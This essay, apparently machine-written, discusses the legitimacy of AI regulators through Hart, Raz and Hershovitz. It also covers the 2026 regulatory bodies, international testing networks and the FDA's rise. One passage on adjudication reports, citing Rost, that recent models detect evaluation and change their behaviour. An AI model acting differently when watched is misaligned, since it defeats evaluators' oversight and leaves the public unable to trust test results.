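# Legitimacy and responsiveness of AI regulators

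## From shared norms to official regulators

AI regulators are public bodies that make, interpret or check rules for companies that build artificial intelligence. Most are very new. The British government opened its AI safety institute in November 2023, the European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, and California and New York passed their first laws on the most capable models in 2025. Regulators deal mainly with frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies usually know more about their models than the regulators' officials do.

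Legitimacy is a regulator's right to rule, judged by moral standards. A regulator can have power, and even public trust, without it. A regulator is responsive if its rules and enforcement tend to change, for good reasons, as conduct, evidence and the norms of the people affected change. A regulator can have either quality without the other. An agency with a sound founding statute may enforce rules that stopped making sense years ago, and a body that follows current practice closely may have no mandate. The older question underlying both is why a group that already shares norms would want officials at all.

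### A norm without officials

Suppose five AI developers, whose researchers know one another, share an unwritten norm that each company tests whether a new model could help someone do serious harm before releasing it. No statute requires the test and no government office checks it. The example is realistic. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, describes developers' voluntary commitments as "the actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems". In September 2026 President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

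In *The Concept of Law*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) distinguished a norm of this kind from a habit. An observer who watches a traffic light for long enough can predict that cars will stop at red, but the drivers also take the red light as a reason to stop, and they criticise anyone who drives through it. Similarly, the testing norm exists only if people at the five companies treat a skipped test as a lapse and hold it against the company that skipped it. Hart called rules that require people to do or refrain from something "primary rules". When the social pressure behind such a rule is serious, people speak of an obligation.

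Hart thought that only a small group with close ties and shared beliefs, in a stable environment, could live by primary rules alone. Size matters because the chance that everyone complies falls as the group grows. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats the chance that a whole group keeps to a convention as the product of each member's chance of doing its part. If each of the five developers tests before 95 per cent of its releases, the chance that all five test in a given round is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. With twenty developers it is about 36 per cent. This norm is meant to ensure that no dangerous model is released untested, so a single failure may defeat its purpose. The formula ignores how competitors react to one another within a round, which could raise or lower the chance that all of them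 test, since rivals may press each other to comply or may treat one company's lapse as an excuse for their own.

### What the officials add

Hart found three defects in a system of primary rules and proposed secondary rules to remedy each one. Secondary rules govern how people identify the primary rules, change them, and establish that someone has broken one.

The first problem with the testing norm is uncertainty. Everyone agrees that a developer tests a new model before release, but the norm doesn't specify whether a lightly retrained version of last year's model counts as new, or whether giving a model to two hundred business customers counts as release. Unwritten norms, like etiquette, don't form a system, and no text or official can settle disagreements about their scope. Hart's remedy is a rule of recognition, a shared criterion for which rules count as the group's rules. It may be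 as simple as an authoritative list, but in Hart's view the decisive step is accepting the list as the proper way to resolve doubts, not writing it down. A testing protocol that an industry group posts online therefore changes little while each company treats it as one opinion among several.

The retraining question also arises under the EU's AI Act, which requires the Commission to define which modifications to a high-risk system are large enough to call for a new assessment. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, often for a narrower task) should not count unless it removes safety layers or otherwise clearly introduces new risks. One could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, but because the Commission is responsible for drawing it, developers at least know whose definition to follow.

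Unwritten norms are also slow to change. In Hart's description, conduct that people once thought optional becomes habitual and then obligatory, while old requirements decay as people first tolerate breaches and later stop noticing them. Nobody can speed this up by decision. Leibo and colleagues explain that people reproduce a convention because of the weight of precedent, so a lone defector can disrupt it but cannot establish a new one until enough of the group moves too. Suppose the testing norm grew up around models that answer questions, and developers then start selling models that act on computers on their own for hours. The old test now misses much of the danger. Every developer may see this and still keep running the old test, because it is the one the others will ask about.

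A rule of change solves this by giving some person or body the power to replace the old requirement with a new one on a set date. It can also allow exemptions, for example by letting an agency excuse a developer from testing a model too weak to matter. Hart imagined an extreme case without this power, in which nobody could release anybody else from an obligation, however pointless it had become.

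Leibo and colleagues distinguish legal norms from all others by this capacity for deliberate change. People can recognise some norms but not state them precisely, such as how close to stand to a conversation partner. Among the norms people can state, they separate laws from proverbs, which have no procedure for amendment and survive because they are easy to remember. Their definition of law is deliberately broad and includes legislatures, courts, regulatory agencies, trade associations and corporate ethics boards. "Test before you release" is currently something like a proverb, easy to remember but not detailed enough to decide a hard case.

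The same theory gives some reason to doubt that changing a written rule will change what people do. On a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour, drivers may all expect one another to do 75. Leibo and colleagues think that practice often comes to match the law as repetition makes a stated rule second nature, but that until then people may comply only where an enforcer could see them. If an agency rewrote the testing rule every six months, each version might be replaced before it became second nature. But stated rules can be especially powerful where no settled practice exists yet, just as players of an unfamiliar card game have only the rules they have just heard to go on. This may well be true of new kinds of AI test.

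The remaining defect is in enforcement. If one company accuses another of running a token test, the other denies it, and nobody has the power to settle whether a breach took place, the dispute can go on indefinitely, and punishment is left to whoever cares enough to inflict it. Hart considered the lack of authoritative rulings a much more serious problem than the lack of official punishment, and observed that many societies remedied the first long before the second. The remedy is a rule of adjudication, which empowers certain people to determine with authority whether someone has broken a rule. A testing institute that could declare a developer's test inadequate would have this power even if it could not fine anyone.

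A power to judge individual cases tends to grow into a power to make rules. Hart pointed out that when a body's verdicts are authoritative, people cannot help treating them as evidence of what the rules are, although inferring a general rule from single cases is unreliable. So an institute that only passes or fails models one at a time will probably end up creating a testing standard case by case, whether or not any legislature gave it that job.

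AI regulators also face a difficulty that Hart's judges did not. Rost notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. An official can therefore settle whether a model passed its test without anyone knowing how the model will behave after release. A final ruling still helps companies plan, but it is less useful to the public, who wanted to know how the model would behave.

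### Enforcement by everyone else

Several of today's AI bodies can only issue findings, which raises the question of why anyone would act on them. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) offers an answer with a model of legal order that has no central enforcer. In the model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and can gain by cheating. Losing one buyer is not enough to deter the seller, but losing both makes cheating unprofitable. The buyers also lose something by boycotting, so neither wants to do it alone, and each has a private view of what counts as cheating.

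Some invented numbers carry this over to AI. A developer saves 5 by skipping a proper test, and each of its two large customers can inflict a loss of 3 by suspending its contract. After one suspension the developer is still 2 ahead; after two it is 1 behind. More generally, if the gain from the breach is g and each customer can impose a loss of c, then deterrence takes both customers whenever

c < g < 2c.

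The customers might be glad to act together, but perhaps one thinks the test was too short and the other thinks it was adequate, or neither knows what the other thinks. They lack a common classification, which a third party could provide by stating publicly which tests were adequate, giving both customers the same cue. Hadfield and Weingast treat law as a classification of conduct as wrongful or not, and its ability to coordinate enforcement depends on its being unambiguous. A customer may go along with a verdict it would not have reached itself, provided it does better under the common scheme than if everyone judged alone.

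Leibo and colleagues give the example of medieval Iceland, taken from Hadfield and Weingast's later work. Iceland had courts and an elected "law speaker", who memorised and recited the law and was the only person who could give a final ruling on what it said. It had no executive to enforce the law. Instead, the victim of a wrong had the right to prosecute and collect compensation, and could sell that right to someone more powerful.

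So a safety institute without legal powers could still matter a great deal if insurers, business customers, investors and the developers' own staff acted on its findings, but they can only do that if they can see them. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US testing centre, a small unit of the Commerce Department, had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. On this model, outsiders lose the information they would use to coordinate.

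In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers are the victims of the cheating, so they have a reason to punish it. This part of the model fits AI imperfectly. A frontier developer's customers may want a stronger model sooner and care little how thoroughly it was tested, while the people a dangerous model would hurt are mostly not customers and have no contract to suspend. Decentralised enforcement may therefore work tolerably for faults that affect buyers, such as unreliable software, but poorly for the catastrophic misuse that most worries governments. That is an argument for giving some official the power to punish as well as to classify.

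### What it costs

Hart wrote that the step from unofficial norms to legislatures, courts and officials brings "solid gains at a certain cost". Hart called the gains in adaptability, certainty and efficiency immense. The risk is that those who hold the organised power will use it to oppress people whose support they can do without.

Where a group has only primary rules, most of its members have to accept them, because otherwise too few people would apply the pressure that keeps the rules in force. That check disappears once officials decide what the rules are. In the extreme case, a legal system can run on Hart's minimum, with officials accepting its basic rules and everyone else merely obeying. Five developers could once have let a useless test lapse by ceasing to care about it. After an agency acquires the power to define an adequate test, its definition stands even if most developers find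 it useless or most of the public find it far too weak.

Hart's story also does not prove that the cures work. The legal philosopher John Gardner (2013), in *Why Law Might Emerge*, treats it as a fable about a possible legal system, not an account of how any actual one began. The fable requires only that people think they have a problem and that secondary rules might solve it, and they could be wrong about both. Gardner suggests that Hart can also be read as saying that acquiring secondary rules is a necessary first step toward certainty and efficiency, with much of the work still to be done. An AI agency can have every power in Hart's scheme and still define the testing rule vaguely, amend it two years late and apply it badly.

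Gardner also points out that if officials need a rule to authorise them, somebody must have had the authority to make that rule, and so on upward. Hart ends this regress with custom. In his account, a legal system ultimately rests only on the settled practice of officials in treating certain sources as law. His formula for Britain is that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law, but the actual custom is less tidy. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Howarth and Stark in which British officials varied in how far they accepted the formula, and some felt bound by parts of international law whatever Parliament might enact. If officials in an old state differ over its most basic rule, a two-year-old AI office can hardly rest on customs of its own, so its standing has to come from whoever created it.

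### The bodies in December 2026

The arrangements below differ in who created each body and in how much of Hart's scheme it received. The two state laws and the South Korean law are described as they were enacted.

| Body or regime | Legal basis | Powers | Budget | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of January 2024; the AI Act | Prepares and helps carry out the Commission's decisions on general-purpose models, which are binding and can include fines | Part of the Commission's budget | European Commission |
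| UK AI Security Institute | No statute of its own; a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests models with developers' cooperation and advises; no binding rules | About $80 million a year | The department's ministers, and through them Parliament |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | No statute of its own; a unit within the Commerce Department's standards institute | Tests models with developers' cooperation; issues guidance | $10 million a year | Commerce Department; informally, a White House office |
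| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025 | Receives incident reports; attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No separate AI agency; existing state offices | Governor, for the emergency services office; voters, for the attorney general |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 | Receives safety disclosures and incident reports; attorney general can sue | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Governor, for the department; voters, for the attorney general |
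| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Science ministry can investigate, order corrections and impose modest fines | Part of the ministry's budget | President and National Assembly |

The European arrangement comes closest to Hart's full set, although the formal powers belong to the Commission, and the Office is part of it. As Novelli and colleagues describe the Act, the Commission can classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it for dangerous behaviour, report incidents and secure it against intruders. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that Novelli and colleagues already thought in 2024 was quickly becoming outdated as smaller models improved. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, secondary legislation that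 takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. A developer can contest its classification, perhaps eventually before the EU's Court of Justice. Novelli and colleagues consider this right essential, but they also expect wealthy companies to use it to delay the stricter duties.

California's law instead requires large frontier developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and then to follow them. The company therefore decides what the testing rule says and keeps much of the power to change it, while a state court can rule on a breach. New York's law is similar. Under this approach, legislators do not have to specify a good test, but a developer with a vague framework has made few specific commitments that it could breach.

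Neither of the two national testing bodies can bind anyone, and ABC News put the American centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The American centre does have a procedure for producing texts. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated 2026) describes work on research, testing, guidelines and standards. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives to someone attempting a task. The centre published the draft on 24 November 2026 and asked for comments until 22 February. A final version could give the five developers in the example the written list they lack. Whether that list becomes a rule of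 recognition will depend on whether the developers and their customers, insurers and employees start treating it as authoritative.

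## What makes a regulator legitimate

Developers and insurers may treat a government's testing standard as authoritative whether or not the body that issued it had the right to do so. A body has perceived legitimacy when people believe it has the right to rule, and they can be mistaken. People also use "legitimate" loosely for a body that is lawful, trusted, popular or good at its job. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, shows that a body can have some of these qualities without others.

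The institute operates lawfully, since a minister may set up a team inside a department and companies may choose to show it their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill. If Parliament passed an act that let the institute seize any model without giving reasons or hearing an appeal, the seizures would be legal, but a developer could still reasonably deny that the institute had the right to carry them out.

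Trust is a willingness to rely on someone. Developers show some trust when they hand over an unreleased model, but people also rely on many advisers who have no right to give them orders. Popularity may mean only that people like the results so far. Most British voters probably have no opinion of a technical team in the science department, but that hardly takes away the team's right to test models.

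Effectiveness is easy to mistake for legitimacy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and because several other national institutes use its testing software. But a hacker who broke into the same models uninvited might find just as many flaws without having any authority to regulate them. Still, performance and legal standing can strengthen or weaken a regulator's claim to legitimacy. Moss (2025), in *Digital Regulation and Questions of Legitimacy*, follows the political theorist Jane Mansbridge in treating legitimacy as a matter of degree. It therefore makes sense to ask how a regulator could have more of it.

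### Belief and justification

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (1922), studied legitimacy as a belief that leads people to obey when nobody is forcing them. He traced this belief to tradition, a leader's charisma, or respect for properly made rules and the offices they create. Modern agencies depend on the last of these, which he called "legal-rational". A compliance officer shows it by following the institute's recommendation without having studied the test, because the recommendation came from the right government office.

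Weber's approach helps predict compliance, but it doesn't distinguish a well-founded belief in a regulator's legitimacy from one spread by a skilful press office. The British political theorist David Beetham objected to this in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). He argued that people's beliefs have to justify the power, and that simply believing it is legitimate is not enough. The holder has to gain and use power according to established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled have to justify those rules, and the ruled have to express consent through their actions. The institute does fairly well on this test with developers, who have agreed to let it in. The British public's consent is harder to identify, beyond its election of the governments that created and kept the institute. Beetham's standard also depends on what a society believes, so a regulator could meet it in a society whose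 shared beliefs were cruel.

The sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) classifies perceived legitimacy by its source. An audience grants pragmatic legitimacy to a body that serves its interests, moral legitimacy to one that it thinks is doing the right thing, and cognitive legitimacy to one that it takes for granted. A developer may welcome the institute because government experts find flaws that its own staff missed. A charity may support the institute because it believes companies should not be left to assess their own systems. If testing before release continued for thirty years, people might no longer be able to imagine a release without it. Support based on self-interest ends when the audience no longer benefits. Taken-for-granted support tends to last longer, but as Moss points out, people may accept an arrangement only because they cannot imagine an alternative, without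 anyone having examined the reasons for it.

### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of when one person ought to follow another's directives, which *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz, 2003) explains and then criticises. If an evaluator asks a developer to delay a release as a favour, the developer weighs the request along with everything else. An order instead replaces some of the developer's other reasons, much as a court's final judgment replaces the claims that the parties brought to it. Raz called this the preemption thesis. Authority in this sense differs from power, since a blackmailer can change what people do without having authority.

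Raz's "normal justification thesis" explains when an order deserves this treatment. Applied to a model evaluator, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some reasons apply to the developer whatever the evaluator decides. It should not help strangers to build weapons, for example, and it should not hold back a useful product without cause.
2. The developer may act on those reasons badly, because it lacks expertise, wants the revenue or cannot coordinate with its rivals.
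3. If the developer treats the evaluator's verdicts as binding, it will probably do what those reasons require more reliably than if it relies on its own judgement.
4. The evaluator therefore has authority over the developer, on the matters for which step 3 is true.

Raz added that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them, which he called the "dependence thesis". An evaluator that failed a model in order to protect a rival company's sales would breach it.

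Counting mistakes is not enough to establish step 3. Take 100 new models, of which 10 are dangerous, and suppose that the two ways of deciding turn out like this:

| Who decides | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Developer follows evaluator | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Let releasing a dangerous model be *w* times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe one. The developer does better to follow the evaluator when

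4*w* + 4 > *w* + 9,

which means when *w* is greater than 5/3. Anyone who takes catastrophic misuse seriously will put *w* far above that, so this evaluator has authority even though it makes more mistakes. If the test were for rude answers, *w* might be below 1, and the developer would do better to ignore it.

If the developer follows the evaluator except when it feels sure that the evaluator is wrong, it might still release some of the four dangerous models that it would have released on its own judgment, because it may have felt equally sure about those. Under Raz's account, the developer may still think about the excluded reasons as long as it does not act on them, and a clearly mistaken order may not be binding. An order based on tests of the wrong version of a model would be an example.

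Someone can have this kind of authority over one person but not another. In Hershovitz's example, a doctor has authority over a patient who knows nothing about medicine, but perhaps not over a patient who is also a doctor. Similarly, an evaluator might have authority over a start-up with no biologists but not over a company with a better biosecurity team than the evaluator's. Hershovitz adds that a sick doctor may still do better to obey a slightly less expert colleague who is not emotionally involved. The same goes for a developer with a launch date and a lot of money at stake. A body can sometimes have authority without expertise. If it can get everyone to drive on the same side of the road, it has authority over which side that is, and a testing body could have authority over which of several equally good test formats companies use.

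The developer also needs a way to know that the evaluator is more reliable. If ten in every hundred models were dangerous, the evaluator would quickly build a track record, but if only one in ten thousand were, the record would build too slowly and the developer would have to judge the evaluator by its methods and staff.

### The democratic objection

Hershovitz objects that, under Raz's thesis, legitimacy depends only on the content of directives and not on how they were made. That is appropriate for doctors and guitar teachers, whose patients and pupils mainly care about results. But people also care how governments reach decisions, and they object to important ones made behind closed doors even when they think the outcome was good. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but in September the framework was still unpublished, according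 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even if the framework is excellent, the people who would bear the risk of a badly tested model had no chance to read it or argue about it.

The objection applies most strongly to setting *w*. Biologists can estimate how many dangerous models a test will miss, but they have no special knowledge of how many delayed medicines are worth accepting to avoid one disaster. Hershovitz argues that experts on moral and political questions are harder to identify than experts on medicine, so nobody has a general claim to settle such questions for everyone else. On this view, treating people as equals requires a procedure in which they take part. Hershovitz also thinks Raz's starting question, what could justify some people in binding others, is misleading because citizens in an ideal democracy bind themselves.

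Hershovitz admits that this ideal is harder to apply to people who voted against a law, since they may not feel that they bound themselves to it. It is also unclear how far the ideal applies to companies, because a developer is not a citizen whose dignity requires a vote. Raz's thesis may therefore be enough to support an evaluator's claim to authority over developers, but not its claim to decide on the public's behalf.

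Raz's theory contains a partial answer. Raz modified and defended the theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), after many readers had found it implausible. A later article, *The Service Conception*, describes its "independence condition", which limits authority to matters on which acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. A wise aunt might choose a better husband for her niece than the niece would, but still have no authority to choose. The condition is unrelated to a regulator's independence from ministers or industry.

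Under this condition, an evaluator can have authority over whether a model is able to design a pathogen, because hardly anyone cares more about making up their own mind on that question than about being right. The evaluator plausibly has no authority over how much risk a country should accept in return for faster medical research. The condition fits democracy imperfectly, because it protects an individual's own decision, and no individual decides an election with millions of voters. To use it against an expert regulator, one has to add that it matters for a people to decide some things together, which Hershovitz thought Raz had neglected.

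### Participation, process and results

Scholars of the European Union distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf separated "input" legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how competently, openly and accountably officials make and carry out decisions. For an AI regulator, a vote in parliament supplies input, a public comment period supplies throughput, and catching a dangerous model before its release supplies output. Schmidt thought that good results could partly make up for weak participation, and vice versa, but that a good process could not make up for a lack of either. A secretive or corrupt process can still damage a regulator's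 standing, whatever its mandate and results.

Regulators also have several audiences, whose demands can be incompatible. Julia Black, a British scholar of regulation, argued in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008) that a regulator can therefore lose one group's support by satisfying another. A developer that shows the UK institute an unreleased model will want its weaknesses kept secret. Academics will want enough detail to repeat the tests, and security officials may want some results withheld from both. No publication policy satisfies all of them, so the institute's managers have to decide whose acceptance they can do without. They could survey these groups to find out who would object, but not to find out whose objection is justified.

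Moss thinks these problems are acute for digital regulators. Effective digital regulation supposedly has to be agile (acting before the evidence is complete), adaptive (moving away from the policy that first authorised it) and collaborative (working closely with the companies). Each quality may improve results, but each also moves the regulator further from the public or closer to industry. Moss argues that evidence alone cannot settle how regulators should trade off values such as free speech and protection from harm, though regulators often reply that they simply follow the evidence. Moss does not want politicians to take the decisions back either, since they usually lack the expertise, and political control is especially worrying where a regulator deals with speech.

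Moss proposes that regulators justify their rules better, by explaining the compromises behind them in language that ordinary people understand and by letting the public question the explanation and help shape the rules. A citizens' jury, a small group selected at random and given time and expert advice, could contribute to a consultation or review a decision afterwards. Moss expects people who lose an argument to accept the outcome more readily if they have heard the reasons, most other people support it, it is not morally objectionable and a later round can reopen it, but acknowledges that this needs testing. An AI developer may release several models while a regulator is still recruiting and briefing a jury, so juries seem better suited to discussing an acceptable level of risk than to judging individual releases.

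*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) extends the concern about legitimacy from regulators to AI systems. Even if a model did exactly what its designers and testers intended, people might still reject its influence over their lives because no institution they recognise had authorised its rules. Abiri cites social media as a precedent. It let far more people publish, but the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the terms. Meta responded by creating a court-like Oversight Board. Abiri argues that such a board can help legitimate how a company moderates speech, but not the company's possession of that power. Abiri therefore wants regulation to pursue legitimacy as a separate goal alongside safety.

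Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, which affects what the evidence can prove. In a survey by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) that Abiri reports, Chinese respondents saw policies as more legitimate if they had a legal form, even without rights guarantees or independent courts, and even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect, in line with other research on procedural justice. This result is somewhat encouraging for a regulator that wants compliance, but it also shows that people may believe a body has a right to rule for reasons that don't establish that right.

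Abiri calls published, stable and consistently applied rules "thin" legality, and warns that organisations can display them while changing little in practice. "Thick" legality requires rules that a political community makes for itself, with reasons addressed to that community and opportunities to challenge them. Abiri derives three principles from this. Integration means making AI rules in institutions that people already accept as lawmakers. Familiarity means explaining those rules in forms the country is used to, such as plain rulebooks with a record of every change. Contestation means giving people affected by a decision an impartial review of it. The UK institute is reasonably well integrated because it is part of a government department, but it is hard to see how a member of the public would contest its choice of what to test.

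### Two thought experiments

Suppose a group of retired scientists tests every frontier model on its own initiative, has never been wrong about what a model can do, and begins ordering developers to cancel releases. On Raz's thesis the group seems to have authority, at least over developers who would do better by obeying it than by thinking for themselves. Yet most people would probably deny that the group may give orders. Part of the explanation is Hershovitz's distinction between authority over what to believe, like a meteorologist's about the weather, and authority over what to do, like that of a police officer directing traffic. Everyone should believe the scientists, and a developer that releases a model they have shown to be dangerous seriously wrongs the people it endangers. But the scientists have no separate complaint that it disobeyed them.

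Suppose the scientists have to choose between stopping every model with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and stopping only those above 5 per cent. Their record on the facts does not help them choose. People who would prefer the other threshold cannot vote them out, and nobody can replace them if their judgement declines. Governments have a duty to listen to the group because it is accurate, but it would have a right to command only if somebody with a mandate appointed it and set the threshold.

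In the opposite case, an AI commissioner wins a fair election but makes the right decision about releases only 40 per cent of the time, less often than a coin toss would. A developer could be right 60 per cent of the time by doing the reverse of what the commissioner decides, so on Raz's thesis the commissioner has no authority over releases.

Whether the election is a good defence of an elected commissioner who is accused of mistakes depends on what the mistakes are. Critics may find the commissioner too tolerant of risk, but if the voters wanted that tolerance, the critics have lost a political argument and the commissioner has as good a claim to decide as anyone. The election is a poor defence if the commissioner keeps misreading laboratory results, because people who voted to have dangerous models stopped are not getting what they voted for.

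Even an incompetent commissioner's orders may deserve some compliance. If each developer obeyed only when it thought the commissioner was right, careless developers would exempt themselves too. A developer therefore has reason to accept a mistaken delay while it publishes its objections and campaigns for a new commissioner. But clearance only permits release, so if the commissioner mistakenly clears a lethal model, all the developer's reasons against releasing it still apply.

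Both cases support what Hershovitz calls a hybrid theory, which judges a body partly by the substance of its directives and partly by the procedure behind them. For AI, this suggests that elected institutions should set the acceptable level of risk and keep the power to dismiss the evaluator, while the evaluator should have the final word on what a model can do for as long as its record justifies it.

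### Authority across borders

This division of labour is simplest when the people who elect the institution also bear the risk, but with frontier models they often do not. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American agencies had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). An official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. British people whom the models might affect had no vote on the American decision, and the institute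 had no legal way to resist it.

The proposed Frontier AI Standards Body, an industry-funded organisation under American leadership, could lack legitimacy outside the United States. Its tests would be voluntary at first but later required to deploy a model in the United States. A French developer that wanted American customers would then have to satisfy examiners who answer to nobody in France. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let such a body arbitrate international standards.

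In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging whether global institutions are legitimate. They thought that the consent of states was too weak a test on its own, since many governments do not represent their people, and that global democracy was too demanding, since nobody knows how to bring it about. Their standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states. It also has three substantive requirements, which are that the institution avoid serious violations of human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and broadly keep to its own procedures and goals. The institution must also give outsiders reliable information to judge whether it meets these conditions, and remain open to revising its goals. Buchanan and Keohane treated the substantive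 requirements as matters of degree, so an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of them more fully.

A US-led testing body would probably have little difficulty with human rights. Unlike the British institute, it would have dependable access to the leading American models, which could be a real benefit. Its obvious weakness is consent. Congress might approve the body, but the Japanese, South Korean and European parliaments would not have done so, and a foreign company's decision to submit a model is a poor substitute for their consent when refusal means losing the American market. The body could also stray from its goals. If foreign models regularly waited longer for testing than American ones, the safety test would be working as a trade barrier.

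Sharing information would also be difficult, because some findings are likely to be sensitive for national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations piece. Allied officials with security clearance could check those findings on behalf of their own publics, and giving allied governments seats on the board would help with consent. Without changes like these, the body might be entitled to set conditions for selling in the United States, but it would have a weak claim to examine models on everyone else's behalf.

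The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, gives foreign governments a much larger role. All of its roughly 180 member states sit in its General Conference, and a 35-member Board of Governors handles most of the important business. The Board designates 13 of its own members, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the Conference elects the other 22 with attention to regional balance. The leading nuclear states can therefore count on seats but cannot fill the Board.

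The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects states under agreements with them. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and the agency's inspectors check the declarations. Many have also accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors see more sites. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no such duty to accept safeguards, but they open some civilian facilities voluntarily.

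An AI agency on this model would have a much better claim to foreign consent than an American body with foreign customers. But it could not keep the exemption for the leading powers, because most inspections would have to take place in the countries with the most advanced developers. Measurement would also be harder, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but how dangerous an AI model appears depends partly on the tester's skill at drawing out its abilities.

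The existing international network of AI institutes is far more modest. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the UK government announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. It works to develop common testing methods. The American centre said in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions (NIST, 2026). That is normal for a national delegation, but it makes the network look more like a negotiation among governments than a neutral authority.

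The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's full capabilities and keep usable records. The members plan to work on AI agents next. Canada's institute separately argued for as much openness about evaluations as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Such a rule would provide some of the information that Buchanan and Keohane require.

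In July the network had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Germany were not members. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany decided to set up its own institute only on 8 June. Evaluators may adopt the guidance because they find it useful, but membership does not give an institute the right to test another country's models.

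## How a new AI body gains authority

The UK AI Security Institute cannot order a developer to do anything, yet developers have fixed their safeguards after reading its findings. A body can get companies to follow it in three main ways. A statute can require them to obey. The body can control something they need, such as a licence or secret information about threats. Or it can have such a reputation for expertise that companies act on its findings without any legal duty.

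One source of authority can lead to another. If a law bans sales without an agency's approval, companies send the agency their data to get it. After some years, the agency's staff have read more applications than any one company has written, including failed ones that companies keep quiet about. Legislators may then trust the agency with further powers. But a statute alone may achieve little. In *Practical Authority* (2013), the political scientists Rebecca Abers and Margaret Keck studied Brazilian river-basin committees. Many had a legal mandate but little influence until their members built up skills and won recognition from others who managed water.

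### How reputation enlarged the FDA's powers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained most of its power over medicines in about 25 years. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), attributes much of that power to the agency's reputation, meaning what several audiences believed about its abilities, intentions and history.

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. No law required safety tests. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir" even though it contained no alcohol. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it. If officials raised no objection within 60 days, the company could usually go ahead.

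The 1938 law did not require proof that a drug worked. FDA officials began asking about effectiveness anyway, because a risky drug might be acceptable for a fatal disease, but only if it did some good. Companies that wanted a quick decision supplied the data. According to Carpenter, the agency was already doing much of what Congress enacted in 1962.

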